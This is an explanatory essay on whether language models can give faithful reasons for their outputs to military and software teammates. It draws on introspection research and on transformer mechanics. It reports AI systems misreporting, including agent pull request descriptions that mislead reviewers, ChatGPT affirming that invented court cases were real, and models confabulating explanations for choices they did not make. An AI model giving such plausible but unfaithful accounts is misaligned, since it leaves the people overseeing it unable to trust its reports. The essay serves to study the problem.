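# Asking AI Teammates for Their Reasons: What Language Models Can and Cannot Explain

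## What an AI teammate is and what its colleagues need explained

People who share a task ask one another for reasons, and they use the answers to judge whom to rely on and when to step in. At a US Army workshop on AI-generated plans, an officer worried that he might have to recommend a course of action (the military term for one candidate plan) to his commander without being able to say why the AI had proposed it. Hawkins, Zaroukian and Raglin (2024) recount his worry in *AI's Not to Reason Why (Because We Don't Know If It Can)*, published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, and point out that he could have asked the AI. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and most current AI agents, will produce an explanation of how it arrived at an answer when prompted. But nobody could tell him whether to believe the explanation, which might be another hallucination, meaning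 fluent text with no basis in fact.

Officers who draft a plan themselves learn the reasons for it as they work, but they miss that step when an AI drafts it. In July 2026, the Army Research Laboratory took an experimental planning system called COA-GPT to a large Army exercise at Fort Irwin in California, aiming to cut planning from days or hours to seconds, according to *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, from the US military's media service, DVIDS. The commander also can't simply wait for the results to judge whether a plan was sound. As *From Reliability to Fit*, an article from the Army War College, points out, a plan that fails may still have been the best one available, and one that succeeds may rest on spurious correlations.

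### Teammates and tools

An AI teammate is an AI system that does part of a shared task with some independence, so that people must coordinate with it as well as operate it. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), which a committee of the US National Academies wrote with military operations in mind, holds that an AI system can belong to a team when its work and the other members' work depend on each other and it carries out its own part with a degree of autonomy. That autonomy is always relative to particular people and particular tasks. The report gives the example of a soldier, who may depend heavily on a gun, a helmet or a map, though none of these is a member of the squad. An AI teammate need not resemble a person, rank equally with people or escape their control. The committee thinks a working animal may be a better comparison than a human colleague.

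The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman dislikes the word "teammate" because he thinks it will mislead users about what they are getting. He prefers "supertools" or "active appliances". The committee conceded that the AI of 2022 fell well short of a good teammate, but kept the word as a goal for designers. Shneiderman's objection seems especially strong when users want reasons, because someone who hears "teammate" may well expect the system to explain itself as a colleague would, and it is unclear whether it can.

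US Army Cyber Command, which operates, defends and attacks computer networks, now assigns AI agents the same work roles as its human staff. Its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, described the arrangement in October (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). Every team of agents checks in with a human team daily, and a governance board decides whether an agent may continue a given task unsupervised. For now, a human stays in the loop on all of the work. The command began in April with a handful of roles, such as data engineer, and has since mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). Eubank also said that an agent could finish in two days what takes an analytics support officer six months. If that is even roughly right, the people who check the work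 cannot redo it themselves, so they have to sample it or ask about it.

Programmers have had such colleagues for longer. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, describe a progression from autocomplete to assistants that write a function on request, and then to agents that take on a whole task, run the tests and submit a pull request. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which someone reviews before it is added. They counted 456,535 pull requests from five such agents up to June 2025, and found that popular projects accepted the agents' requests less often than those of human developers.

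The reviewer of an agent's pull request sees the changed code and the agent's description of the change, which do not always agree. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) warns that agents write these descriptions without human oversight and so may mislead reviewers at scale. According to research summarised in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), projects are less likely to accept pull requests with mismatched descriptions and take longer to merge them. A reviewer can check the description against the code, but has no such easy way to check the agent's statement of why it chose one fix over another.

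### What colleagues need to know of one another

Psychologists who study teams call this knowledge a mental model. A person uses it to describe a system, explain what it is doing and predict what it will do next. A shared mental model is the agreement between teammates' models. It covers the equipment, the task, how the team works and the teammates themselves, including what each can and cannot do and is currently trying to do. The National Academies committee cites evidence that teams coordinate and perform better when their members' models are similar and accurate.

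The committee describes an experiment in which researchers put a synthetic teammate into a three-member crew controlling a remotely piloted aircraft. The synthetic teammate could exchange messages with the two humans in restricted natural language and answer their questions, but it did not anticipate what they would need to know. They had to keep requesting information, which delayed the processing of targets. Over time the humans adopted its habits, and coordination broke down across the whole crew.

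The committee drew on earlier research to list what people should know about an AI teammate. Suppose a planning system recommends sending a fuel convoy by the northern road. Its colleagues need to know its purpose (fuel at the forward units by dawn), its plan (which trucks, which road, what time) and, once the trucks are moving, its progress. They need to know its limits (what data it takes into account, which situations it handles badly, how it tends to err). They also need to know how confident it is, and the committee separates several sources of uncertainty. Data may be missing or stale, the system may combine them badly, its projection of events may be wrong, and the chosen action may not bring the intended result.

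Last, they need the reason when the system does something they did not expect. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed what philosophers and psychologists know about such requests. One of his main findings is that people ask for contrastive explanations. For example, they ask why the convoy is taking the northern road *instead of* the shorter southern one. Miller calls the unchosen alternative the foil. He also finds that people rarely want the complete cause of an event and expect only the one or two causes that matter to them, so a good answer depends on who is asking. Kong, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, group the people who ask by role. Ordinary users want something short and simple, while pilots and operators of military systems want technical detail from their own field. Developers want to debug the model,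 and regulators want to know whether it meets the rules.

### Before, during and after the task

A person working with an AI system needs different information at different times. Explanations of the system's purpose, limits and plan belong largely in training and briefing. During the work, a busy operator needs to see the system's current state and next action in a form that takes little attention, which the National Academies committee calls display transparency. It reserves the word *explainability* for information about the logic or factors behind something the system has already done or recommended. In fast operations, the committee expects people to decide from the display and to use explanations mainly to improve their mental models for next time. The officer at the workshop, however, had some time before anyone acted on the recommendation, so an explanation could have changed the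 decision.

Researchers disagree about how much explanation can wait until after a mission. Some argue that when a system keeps learning, what people learned about it in training will go out of date, so the real-time display has to show more. Others reply that people under pressure have no attention to spare, so they have to gain most of their understanding before or after the mission. The committee left this as a question for research.

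Armies already hold after-action reviews, in which the members of a team go over a finished mission, first individually and then together, using video and communication recordings. They look for errors and sort them by whether someone misread the situation, made a wrong decision or carried out a sound decision badly. Medical schools do something similar after simulated emergencies.

*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2025) describes an after-action review for teams of people and AI agents. A person and an AI agent have fifteen minutes to build a house together in the video game Minecraft, while software logs events and records what each of them sees. Afterwards, the person replays the two videos side by side and types questions to GPT-4, a language model that has been given the log and a description of the mission.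 For example, if the agent kept chopping wood when the person already had plenty, the person can ask which phase of its program the agent was in at that moment and learn how to work with it in the next round.

This works because of what the log contains. The wood-chopping agent follows a decision tree, a set of written rules, and the software records which branch was active at each event. GPT-4 may still misread the log, but the cause is there to be read. Gu and colleagues also provide an agent that runs on a language model, and for that agent the software saves the conversation with the human player. There is no branch to look up. (They had designed a user study of the tool when they published, but had not yet run it.)

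### Four things people call an explanation

Suppose the officer asks why the system recommends the northern road. Any of these replies would pass as an explanation:

- "The northern bridges can carry loaded fuel trucks and the southern ones can't." This is a justification: it gives grounds for thinking the answer a good one.
- "Your request listed the northern road first, and with the order reversed the model would have picked the southern." This is a causal account of how the system came to produce the answer.
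- "If the river rises another metre, it will switch to the southern road." This is a forecast of what the system will do.
- "It is a language model that drafts plans from the text your staff supply, and it has no live road data." This is a description of the system in general.

It is easy to have one of these without the others. The justification may be excellent, because the staff can confirm that the bridges hold, even though the model's choice depended only on the order of the list. Someone who thought the bridges caused the choice would then forecast badly, and would be surprised when the model responded to a reordered request by sending the next convoy south. The causal account may be true and still give the commander no reason to prefer the northern road. It would not help much with a forecast either if tomorrow's request arrived as a map, with no order to it. A sergeant who has worked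 with the system for months may correctly forecast nine out of ten of its choices from experience, without knowing how it makes them or having a view on whether they are wise. The general description could be accurate in every line and still fit a recommendation of the southern road just as well.

Philosophers distinguish justification from cause for people too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. A good reason for the tax may be that it will reduce child obesity, but the government's actual reason is that some of its members own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. Miller cites a related distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that "why" can mean *how come* or *what for*. Planets are round because of physics, not for any purpose, while ball bearings are round because a designer wanted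 them to roll. A language model asked "why" will usually answer *what for*, giving purposes and considerations, though the questioner may need to know *how come*.

AI researchers encountered the difference between causal explanations and justifications early. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s used hand-written rules, and many explained their outputs by listing the rules they had applied. This was a causal account of a sort, and users found it unsatisfying. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) reports that developers then added justifications, which some researchers credited with increasing adoption. The same review cautions that justification can turn into persuasion. *Modelling GDPR-Compliant Explanations for Trustworthy AI* (2021) also lists causal and justificatory explanations as separate types.

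Justification differs from description, explanation and prediction, which are all about the teammate and together make up a mental model of it. The statement about the bridges is only about bridges, so a commander could accept it, act on it and be right without learning anything about the system that will draft the next plan. This matters less between human colleagues, because a person who gives good grounds for a choice has often made it on those grounds, although people also sometimes sincerely make up their reasons afterwards, which psychologists call confabulation. With a language model, it is less obvious that the grounds it gives are the ones that led to its choice, and the way it produces text helps to show why.

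### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers, often many dozens. Each layer does arithmetic that updates each token's list using information from the tokens before it, then passes the results to the next layer. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. They differ for every input, whereas the model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training, stay fixed while it answers.

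From the last layer the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

where *T*, the temperature, is a setting that the operator chooses. Say that only two tokens are in the running, "northern" with a score of 2 and "southern" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are about 73% and 27%; at 0.5 they are about 88% and 12%. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text, and runs the whole computation again for the next token.

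So the officer's system, with the same request and the same activations, might have recommended the southern road about one time in four. Hawkins and colleagues note that users will not always get the same answer to the same question, which makes such systems harder to test and rely on. This also complicates explanation, because part of what caused the answer "northern" may be a random draw, and hardly anyone would offer that to a commander as a reason.

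Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they give a final answer. Each token a model writes becomes part of the text it works from, so the reasoning can affect what comes after it. Hawkins and colleagues mention a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people hastily conclude that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Some models make the same mistake, but less often when prompted to reason step by step. However, a chain of thought is also text, and it does not contain the activations that produced it.

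They also do not appear in the reply when someone later asks "why?". The question becomes part of the text, and the model generates a reply by the same procedure it uses for everything else. The reply may match what went on in the layers when the model wrote "northern", but nothing in the procedure guarantees this.

### Plausible, faithful, and the gap between

Researchers use the term self-explanation for a model's own statement, in words, of why it gave an output. They judge whether it is plausible, meaning that it convinces the reader, and separately whether it is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what produced the output. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) states that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model was right. Only a causal account can be faithful or unfaithful, so the remark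 about the bridges becomes unfaithful when someone offers it as the cause of the system's choice.

A faithful explanation doesn't guarantee a good answer, either. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model can get something wrong and faithfully explain how. If the system sends the convoy over a bridge that collapsed last week, and explains that it relied on a description of the roads from last month, the advice is terrible but the explanation lets the staff find the error. They worry more about a convincing explanation that hides what actually drove the answer. How convincing an explanation is also depends on the reader. In their example, a medical explanation full of technical terms may impress a layperson, while a doctor sees the flaw in it.

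There is some reason to expect a model's explanations of itself to be more plausible than faithful. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that self-explanations are plausible by default, and suggests that one cause is training on human feedback, in which developers adjust a model towards the replies that human raters prefer. Raters can tell whether an explanation reads well but cannot see the model's activations, so their ratings carry little direct information about faithfulness. This argument about incentives does not show that any particular explanation is false. Checking an explanation is hard because nobody can observe the decision process directly, so every test relies on a proxy for it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, with results that can vary by task and by model.

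The explainability gap is the difference between what colleagues need to know about why a system acted and what they can reliably learn from the system or from any method applied to it. The gap concerns reasons in particular, since plans and progress are comparatively easy to supply from a log of what the agent did and when. In 2022, the National Academies committee doubted that anyone would be able to explain systems of this kind "on a deep, causal level."

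One response, which Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest, is to treat self-explanations as arguments to weigh rather than as reports of how the model reached its conclusion. A medical system, for instance, would set out the evidence for and against each diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. Yet they also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which is hard to reconcile with their suggestion. Each position is probably right about a different situation. The officer with one plan, a map and an afternoon can check the bridges himself, and if they hold, it hardly matters why the system chose them. The board at Army Cyber Command has to decide whether an agent may do next month's work unsupervised. Good arguments for last month's answers are not enough to decide that, because the agent may have reached those answers by a method that fails on the next task.

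## How questioning works on people, and where it fails

The board at Army Cyber Command would presumably also question a human officer before trusting him with next month's work. It might ask how he found an intruder on the network, or why he ignored an alarm, and treat his answers as evidence of how he works. Psychologists have tested such answers by controlling the cause of a choice and then asking people why they made it. People explain their choices less accurately than they expect to, but how much less depends a good deal on what the psychologists ask about and when they ask.

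### The stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a study presented to shoppers as a consumer survey. They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality, and why. People tended to pick from the right of the row, and they preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether position might have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance, as if they had misheard the question or the interviewer were mad.

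The shoppers may never have noticed the order, but people can also miss the influence of something they remember. Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name things such as a detergent. Memorising a related pair roughly doubled the chance of the associated answer, such as Tide for the detergent, from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

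People also say they were influenced by things that had no detectable effect on them. In another of the studies, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Cutting the description made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had made the scene more moving.

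Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly lead someone to make it, using ideas they share with everyone around them, rather than by remembering how they made it. If so, an outsider should be able to guess the explanation. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read a job applicant's file and rate her in four ways. The researchers varied five facts about the applicant, including her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women then said how much each fact had influenced each rating. Observers who never saw the file estimated how such facts would influence their own judgments. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

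| Rating of the applicant | Readers' reports and the actual effects | Readers' reports and observers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers knew what had shaped their view of her intelligence, but the observers were just as accurate about it (0.98), presumably because everyone knows that good grades make a person seem clever. For the other ratings, readers and observers made much the same mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a report shows self-awareness only if it is more accurate than that of an observer who has only a general description of the situation. The extra accuracy would be a sign of privileged access, meaning information about oneself that a person can use in a report but an outside observer cannot. Critics soon reanalysed the data on the job applicant and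 argued that it does contain evidence of such access.

We can't use these studies to estimate how often people are wrong about their reasons in ordinary life, because Nisbett and Wilson deliberately chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though most of the things they expected to influence people had no effect. They also concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that a shopper who named some other cause may have been right that it mattered more. The philosophical article *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics about introspection are wrong about what it targets in the stocking case. It seems possible for a shopper to report accurately that she liked the feel of a pair and still be wrong about why she preferred it to three identical ones. Nisbett and Wilson also accept that people have private knowledge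 of what they are attending to, feeling and intending.

### Defending a choice one did not make

The stocking study also couldn't show that any particular shopper was wrong, since someone who took the rightmost pair might have chosen it in any position. Johansson, Hall and colleagues avoided this problem in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand the person the photograph they had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

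People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% when counting those they picked out in an interview afterwards. The similarity of the two faces did not affect the rate. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) had people taste jams and smell teas, then secretly switched the samples. People detected no more than a third of these switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

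People who missed a swap explained a choice they had not made. Some plainly confabulated, praising a feature that only the substituted face had, so that a man who had picked a blonde woman might say he chose her for her dark hair. Others gave a reason that could only have come from the original choice, such as a smile, while holding a picture of a solemn face. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap gave those with and without a swap the same scores for emotion, detail and certainty. The explanations were also about the same length, so a listener couldn't have picked out the confabulated ones by how they sounded.

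If true and false explanations sound alike, we can't tell them apart by how they sound, but most of them could still be true. The result therefore doesn't justify the radical reading that Johansson and colleagues mention, in which people confabulate as a rule and truthful reports need special evidence. The choices also mattered little to the participants, and the researchers have no doubt that most people would have caught the swaps if told to look for them. An officer who had spent a day planning a northern route would surely notice if someone credited him with the southern one. People's overconfidence seems more likely to carry over to serious work. When the interviewer described such an experiment to participants who had noticed none of the swaps, 84% said they would have noticed.

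### What people can report, and when

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, accept that people often give wrong reasons, but attribute this to the questions they are asked. In their model, people can reliably report what is in short-term memory, which holds the few things they are currently attending to. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head may hold "7 times 45", then "315", then "765", and can say each aloud. Nobody can report how they knew that 3 and 4 make 7, because they retrieve the answer from long-term memory without any intermediate steps to attend to. As a longer task becomes automatic with practice, its intermediate steps also stop passing through short-term memory, so an expert may have less to report than a beginner.

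The most reliable method is to have people think aloud as they work, which may slow them slightly but shouldn't change how they do the task. Asking them to *explain* what they are doing is riskier, because they then have to attend to things they would otherwise have ignored. Questions asked after the task should come immediately and concern one particular occasion. A general question such as "How did you do these tasks?" prompts people to theorize about themselves. So does a question about motives, since people may never have attended to the reason for their action.

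The wording of the question matters as well. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether someone solved a puzzle by first aiming at an intermediate goal, X. If she asks "Did you use X as a subgoal?", the person can say yes without remembering anything. An answer of X is better evidence if she asks which subgoals, if any, the person used. The evidence is stronger still if the person mentions X unprompted while recounting the solution.

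In an experiment that the psychologist Norman Maier published in 1931, people had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other. When people got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Nisbett and Wilson doubt that even these people remembered its effect, because others who had first seen a useless hint credited that one instead. Ericsson and Simon point out that the people who didn't mention the hint described the solution as arriving all at once, while everyone who described more than one step reported the hint. It seems that people could describe how they reached the solution when there had been steps to attend to.

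Even under good conditions, people leave things out of their reports. They stop talking when a task becomes demanding, and chess grandmasters considering a move often don't mention the information that let them recognise it. By these standards, the usual question between colleagues, "Why did you do that?", is a poor one because it comes late and asks for a cause.

### How people weigh the features of a choice

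There is one common kind of choice whose causes people seem to know well. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, studied choices between options that differ in several ways, such as homes to rent. On the textbook model, a person gives each attribute *k* a weight *w*ₖ, scores each home on it as *x*ₖ, and picks the home with the higher total value:

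*V* = Σₖ *w*ₖ*x*ₖ

If someone choosing a home gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20, a home that scores 0.5 for size and 0.9 for its kitchen is worth 0.555 to her. One that scores 0.8 and 0.2 is worth 0.64, so she takes the larger home with the worse kitchen. Many people use shortcuts instead, such as judging by one attribute alone. Earlier researchers had assumed that everybody used the weighted sum of all the attributes. Morris and colleagues found that only 40% did, and think the assumption led researchers to misjudge how much people know.

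Each participant made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films described by nine attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute and which shortcuts they had used. The researchers fitted mathematical models to the choices to estimate the weights and shortcuts each person had used. Reported and estimated weights correlated on average at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and at 0.57 in a study of films. People reported their shortcuts less accurately. Between 35% and 47% described their whole combination of shortcuts correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. When asked to predict the correlation for homes, 147 decision scientists guessed 0.44 on average, and none guessed higher than 0.80.

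Morris and colleagues then ran the comparison that Nisbett and Wilson had called for. They showed observers all of a participant's choices and paid them to report that person's weights accurately. The participants were not paid for accuracy but were still more accurate than the observers. For homes, their reports accounted for twice as much of the variation in the weights as the observers' reports did, and for films, five times as much. This is good evidence against the idea that people know no more about their choices than an informed stranger. The participants may not have been introspecting, though. Someone who knows from experience that she hates small flats could work out her weights from that. The researchers think this is unlikely to fully explain the result, partly because people with more experience of such choices were no more accurate.

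The conditions favoured accurate reports. Participants saw the attributes in a table, had to wait seven seconds before each choice, and knew to pay attention to how they were choosing. In the studies of homes, around half of them used a single attribute, which is easy to report, although the correlations stayed high when those participants were excluded (0.75 and 0.82). Accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and nothing the researchers measured explained much of the difference. In a student thesis on food choices, Farber (2026) found much less awareness. The top of the participants' stated rankings matched what their choices implied for only 12.9% of 471 people. But some of the mismatch may be estimation error, because he had only 27 choices from each person, and Morris and colleagues had found in simulations that they needed a large number to estimate one person's weights.

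Attention helps reconcile the stocking and rented-home results. The size of a home was on the screen and people were attending to it, as Ericsson and Simon's model requires, whereas hardly anyone shopping for stockings attends to their position. People can probably tell a colleague which considerations they weighed and roughly how much each counted, but they are much worse at noticing an influence they never thought of as a consideration. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) describes a parallel experiment on language models.

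### Why it still helps to ask

When people explain why they did something, their answer may mix memory, inference and invention, and they often can't tell which is which. Their colleagues have some chance of telling, because they have other information besides the answer.

A person has a lasting memory of an episode, so his colleagues can ask about that particular occasion. This helps them tell whether he is remembering his reasons or theorizing about them. If he immediately recalls phoning the engineers about a certain bridge, and the detail fits what they already know, he is probably remembering. Ericsson and Simon cite an inquiry into disorientation among combat pilots, in which interviewers asked each pilot to think of one occasion and describe what he had seen, heard or felt that brought it on. Asking early helps, because Nisbett and Wilson expect explanations to become more stereotyped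 as memory fades.

He is also a stable person who will still be planning routes next week, so his colleagues can ask him again and compare what he says he cares about with a long run of his decisions. The comparison can expose a stated priority that never affects what he does. Morris and colleagues relied on the same stability when they fitted one set of weights to 100 choices. Over time, his colleagues also learn which mistakes he makes, such as always underestimating driving times.

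A person being questioned would lose some of his reputation, and perhaps his post, if he were caught in a contradiction. This gives him a reason to admit what he doesn't know, and it makes lying risky, because a liar has to keep his story consistent under questions he didn't prepare for. The risk of being caught does much less to prevent confabulation, because a person who confabulates believes his own story and isn't trying to hide anything. Nisbett and Wilson recount an experiment by Goethals and Reckman, who recorded high-school students' opinions on busing to integrate schools and later had a persuasive student change their minds. The researchers then asked the students to recall their original opinions, warning that they would check the answers against the record. Students who had supported busing now recalled, on average, having opposed it.

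*Giving a reason commits a person to it.* If he says he chose the northern road because the southern bridges were too weak, and engineers then strengthen those bridges, he ought to reconsider. If he won't, his colleagues have learned that the bridges were not his whole reason. People can also become committed to reasons that were false when they gave them. Johansson and colleagues mention a further experiment in which swapping people's choices changed their later preferences. So an invented reason might describe the last decision badly and still predict the next one fairly well.

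His colleagues can use *independent witnesses and records*, such as his phone log, the marked-up map and the sergeant who was in the room, to catch false statements of fact even when he makes them sincerely. The experimenters in the face study could identify the missed swaps because they knew which face each person had pointed to. Sometimes one person's record isn't enough. The effect of position on which stockings people chose appeared only in a tally of many shoppers.

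Finally, the captain and his questioners have a *shared cognitive make-up*. If he mentions only the bridges, another officer can guess that he also thought about fuel and ambushes, and will ask about whatever would have worried her. She can also notice when he gives a reason that nobody would act on. But she shares his blind spots. The observers in the job-applicant study made the same mistakes as the readers, and an explanation of the stockings that left out their position would have sounded complete to almost anyone.

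A language model may lack any of these features, and researchers can test for each:

- **Memory:** does anything from the moment of the decision, beyond the text, remain available when someone asks about it?
- **Stability:** does the model give the same reason tomorrow, or when the question is worded differently?
- **Cost of contradiction:** does the prospect of being caught out change what it says?
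- **Commitment:** if the stated reason no longer holds, does its decision change?
- **Witnesses and records:** what evidence, apart from its own account, could show that the reason is false?
- **Shared make-up:** can a person correctly guess what its explanation left out?

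## What happens when a model is asked to explain an earlier answer

Suppose the officer's planning system has recommended the northern road, and he types "Why?". Each request to a model is "independent and stateless", according to OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for developers. To make a conversation, the software has to send the earlier messages again. The exchange therefore goes like this:

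1. The officer's request reaches the model as text, and the model writes its recommendation token by token, then stops.
2. The officer types "Why?". The software joins his request, the recommendation and the new question into one text, with labels marking who wrote which part, and sends all of it to the model.
3. The model continues that text, again token by token, until the explanation is complete.

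The model has no separate procedure for questions about itself, and the labels that mark some of the text as its own can be wrong. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) describes software that covertly replaces every "the" in a model's answer with another word while the model is still writing. In one trial, a version of Alibaba's Qwen was asked how many days there are in a week, and the software inserted "rowboat" into its answer. The model apologised and explained that it had meant to write "That's all!". Like the man who praised the dark hair of a woman he had not chosen, the model explained a choice it had not made, although one trial can't show how often models do this.

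A model also treats an answer differently depending on whether the answer is labeled as its own. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025) reports that a model tends to stick with its earlier answer when that answer is visible, though models also change their answers when challenged. The tendency to stick almost disappeared when the researchers told the model that the answer came from a different model.

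### Sarkar's argument

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a model's account of its own answer isn't an explanation. The model writes that account in a separate run. To explain the mechanism, the account would have to draw on the training data, weights or activations that produced the answer. If the model can't access that information while writing the account, the account can't reflect it and has no special authority about the answer. Sarkar calls such statements "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to explain. He thinks even "rationalisation" is too generous a word, since it implies that some reflection took place.

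He doesn't think it helps to ask for the answer and the explanation together, as in "What is the capital of France? Explain your answer." The request may change the answer, and perhaps improve it, but the explanation still has no basis in the mechanism.

Sarkar's main worry is that exoplanations give people false confidence. He cites the New York lawyers who filed a brief containing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that they were and that he could find them in the standard legal databases. Sarkar proposes that a system asked for an explanation should state that it can't explain its own behaviour, and then offer arguments for and against what it wrote. He thinks such arguments can be valuable. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula mostly needs to know what the formula does, and a model can often describe that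 well even though it can't explain how it came up with the formula.

Herrewijnen and colleagues repeat Sarkar's argument but conclude only that genuine introspection is *unlikely*. Their version is easier to defend because Sarkar's depends on the "if", which may not fully hold. A model has no copy of its training data and cannot read out the weights it uses, but it may have some access to its earlier activations.

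An explanation can also be correct without any such access. A model might have learned from its training text that language models often favour the first option in a list, and infer that the order of the roads probably affected its choice. That would be inference rather than introspection. An outside expert could have told the officer the same thing, but the explanation would still be useful to him if it were true.

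### What remains of the earlier computation

Most current models pass information between tokens by a mechanism called attention. At each attention layer, every token contributes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, as *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) explains. A later token computes a third list, its query, and compares it with the keys to decide how much of each value to take in. In the standard version, token *n* receives

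*o*ₙ = Σᵢ *a*ₙᵢ*v*ᵢ, where *a*ₙᵢ = exp(*q*ₙ·*k*ᵢ/√*d*) / Σⱼ exp(*q*ₙ·*k*ⱼ/√*d*)

Here *q*, *k* and *v* are the queries, keys and values, *d* is the length of a key, and the sums run over the tokens up to and including *n*. A token's value counts more when its key matches the query better. The software usually keeps the keys and values in a memory store called the KV cache, so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new token.

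Since the sums never include later tokens, nothing the officer types afterwards can change the keys and values of the earlier text. *CSR* (2026), which is about running robots on language models, relies on this to reuse old computations. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) states it as a formal proposition and describes the cache as the exact internal state of the system, meaning it holds everything the model needs from the past to continue.

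When the officer asks why, the keys and values from the moment the model wrote "northern" are still available. If the software has deleted them, it can recompute them, apart from small rounding differences, by running the same model on the same text. The model can draw on them as it writes its explanation. Sarkar's "if" condition is therefore not met for activations, at least within a single unbroken conversation. Nothing in the architecture prevents a model from using its earlier computations in an explanation, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

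*MEMENTO* (2026) provides evidence that models use more than the words of the earlier text. The researchers trained models to summarise each block of their reasoning and then continue with the block hidden. The models computed each summary's keys and values while they could still see the block. When the researchers recomputed the keys and values without the block, keeping the summaries' wording the same, accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, fell from 66.1% to 50.8%. The original keys and values evidently held useful information that the words did not. But the experiment tested problem-solving, and a model might use such information to finish a calculation without being able to describe it.

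The model's structure also makes any description likely to be incomplete. Each layer can read only the keys and values that the same layer computed for earlier tokens. Whatever the model worked out in its last few layers before writing "northern" is therefore available only to the last few layers at each later token, where little computation remains to put it into words. The model could still express some of it gradually, because each token it writes goes back in at the first layer. To test more directly what a model can report about its activations, researchers plant a concept in them and ask the model whether it notices anything, a method called concept injection.

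Sometimes a random draw determines a model's answer, so there is no underlying reason for the model to report. In an experiment in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers showed a model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly. Every run had the same text up to that point, and therefore the same internal state, so the model had not yet chosen a particular option. Once a run had produced an option, the model's later preferences matched it about 99% of the time, and its explanations were also consistent with it. The officer's system may have behaved the same way. If the random draw had produced "southern", the system would probably have given him a confident case for the southern road.

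The same researchers also wrote a secret choice and a reason for it into the text beforehand, and the model gave that reason when asked. Models seem able to report a reason well enough when it is in the text.

### When the record is gone

All of this assumes that the model answering "Why?" is the one that made the recommendation and has the same text in its context. In practice, the model or the text has often changed.

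| What has happened since the answer | What the model has when someone asks why |
|---|---|
| The user has started a new session | Nothing, unless someone supplies the old text |
| The software has removed the earlier chain of thought | The question and answer, with activations recomputed without the reasoning |
| The software has summarised the conversation to save space | The summary, and perhaps the latest messages in full |
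| A different model has taken over | Text it can read, from which it computes its own activations |
| Another agent did the work | Whatever that agent wrote down or passed on |

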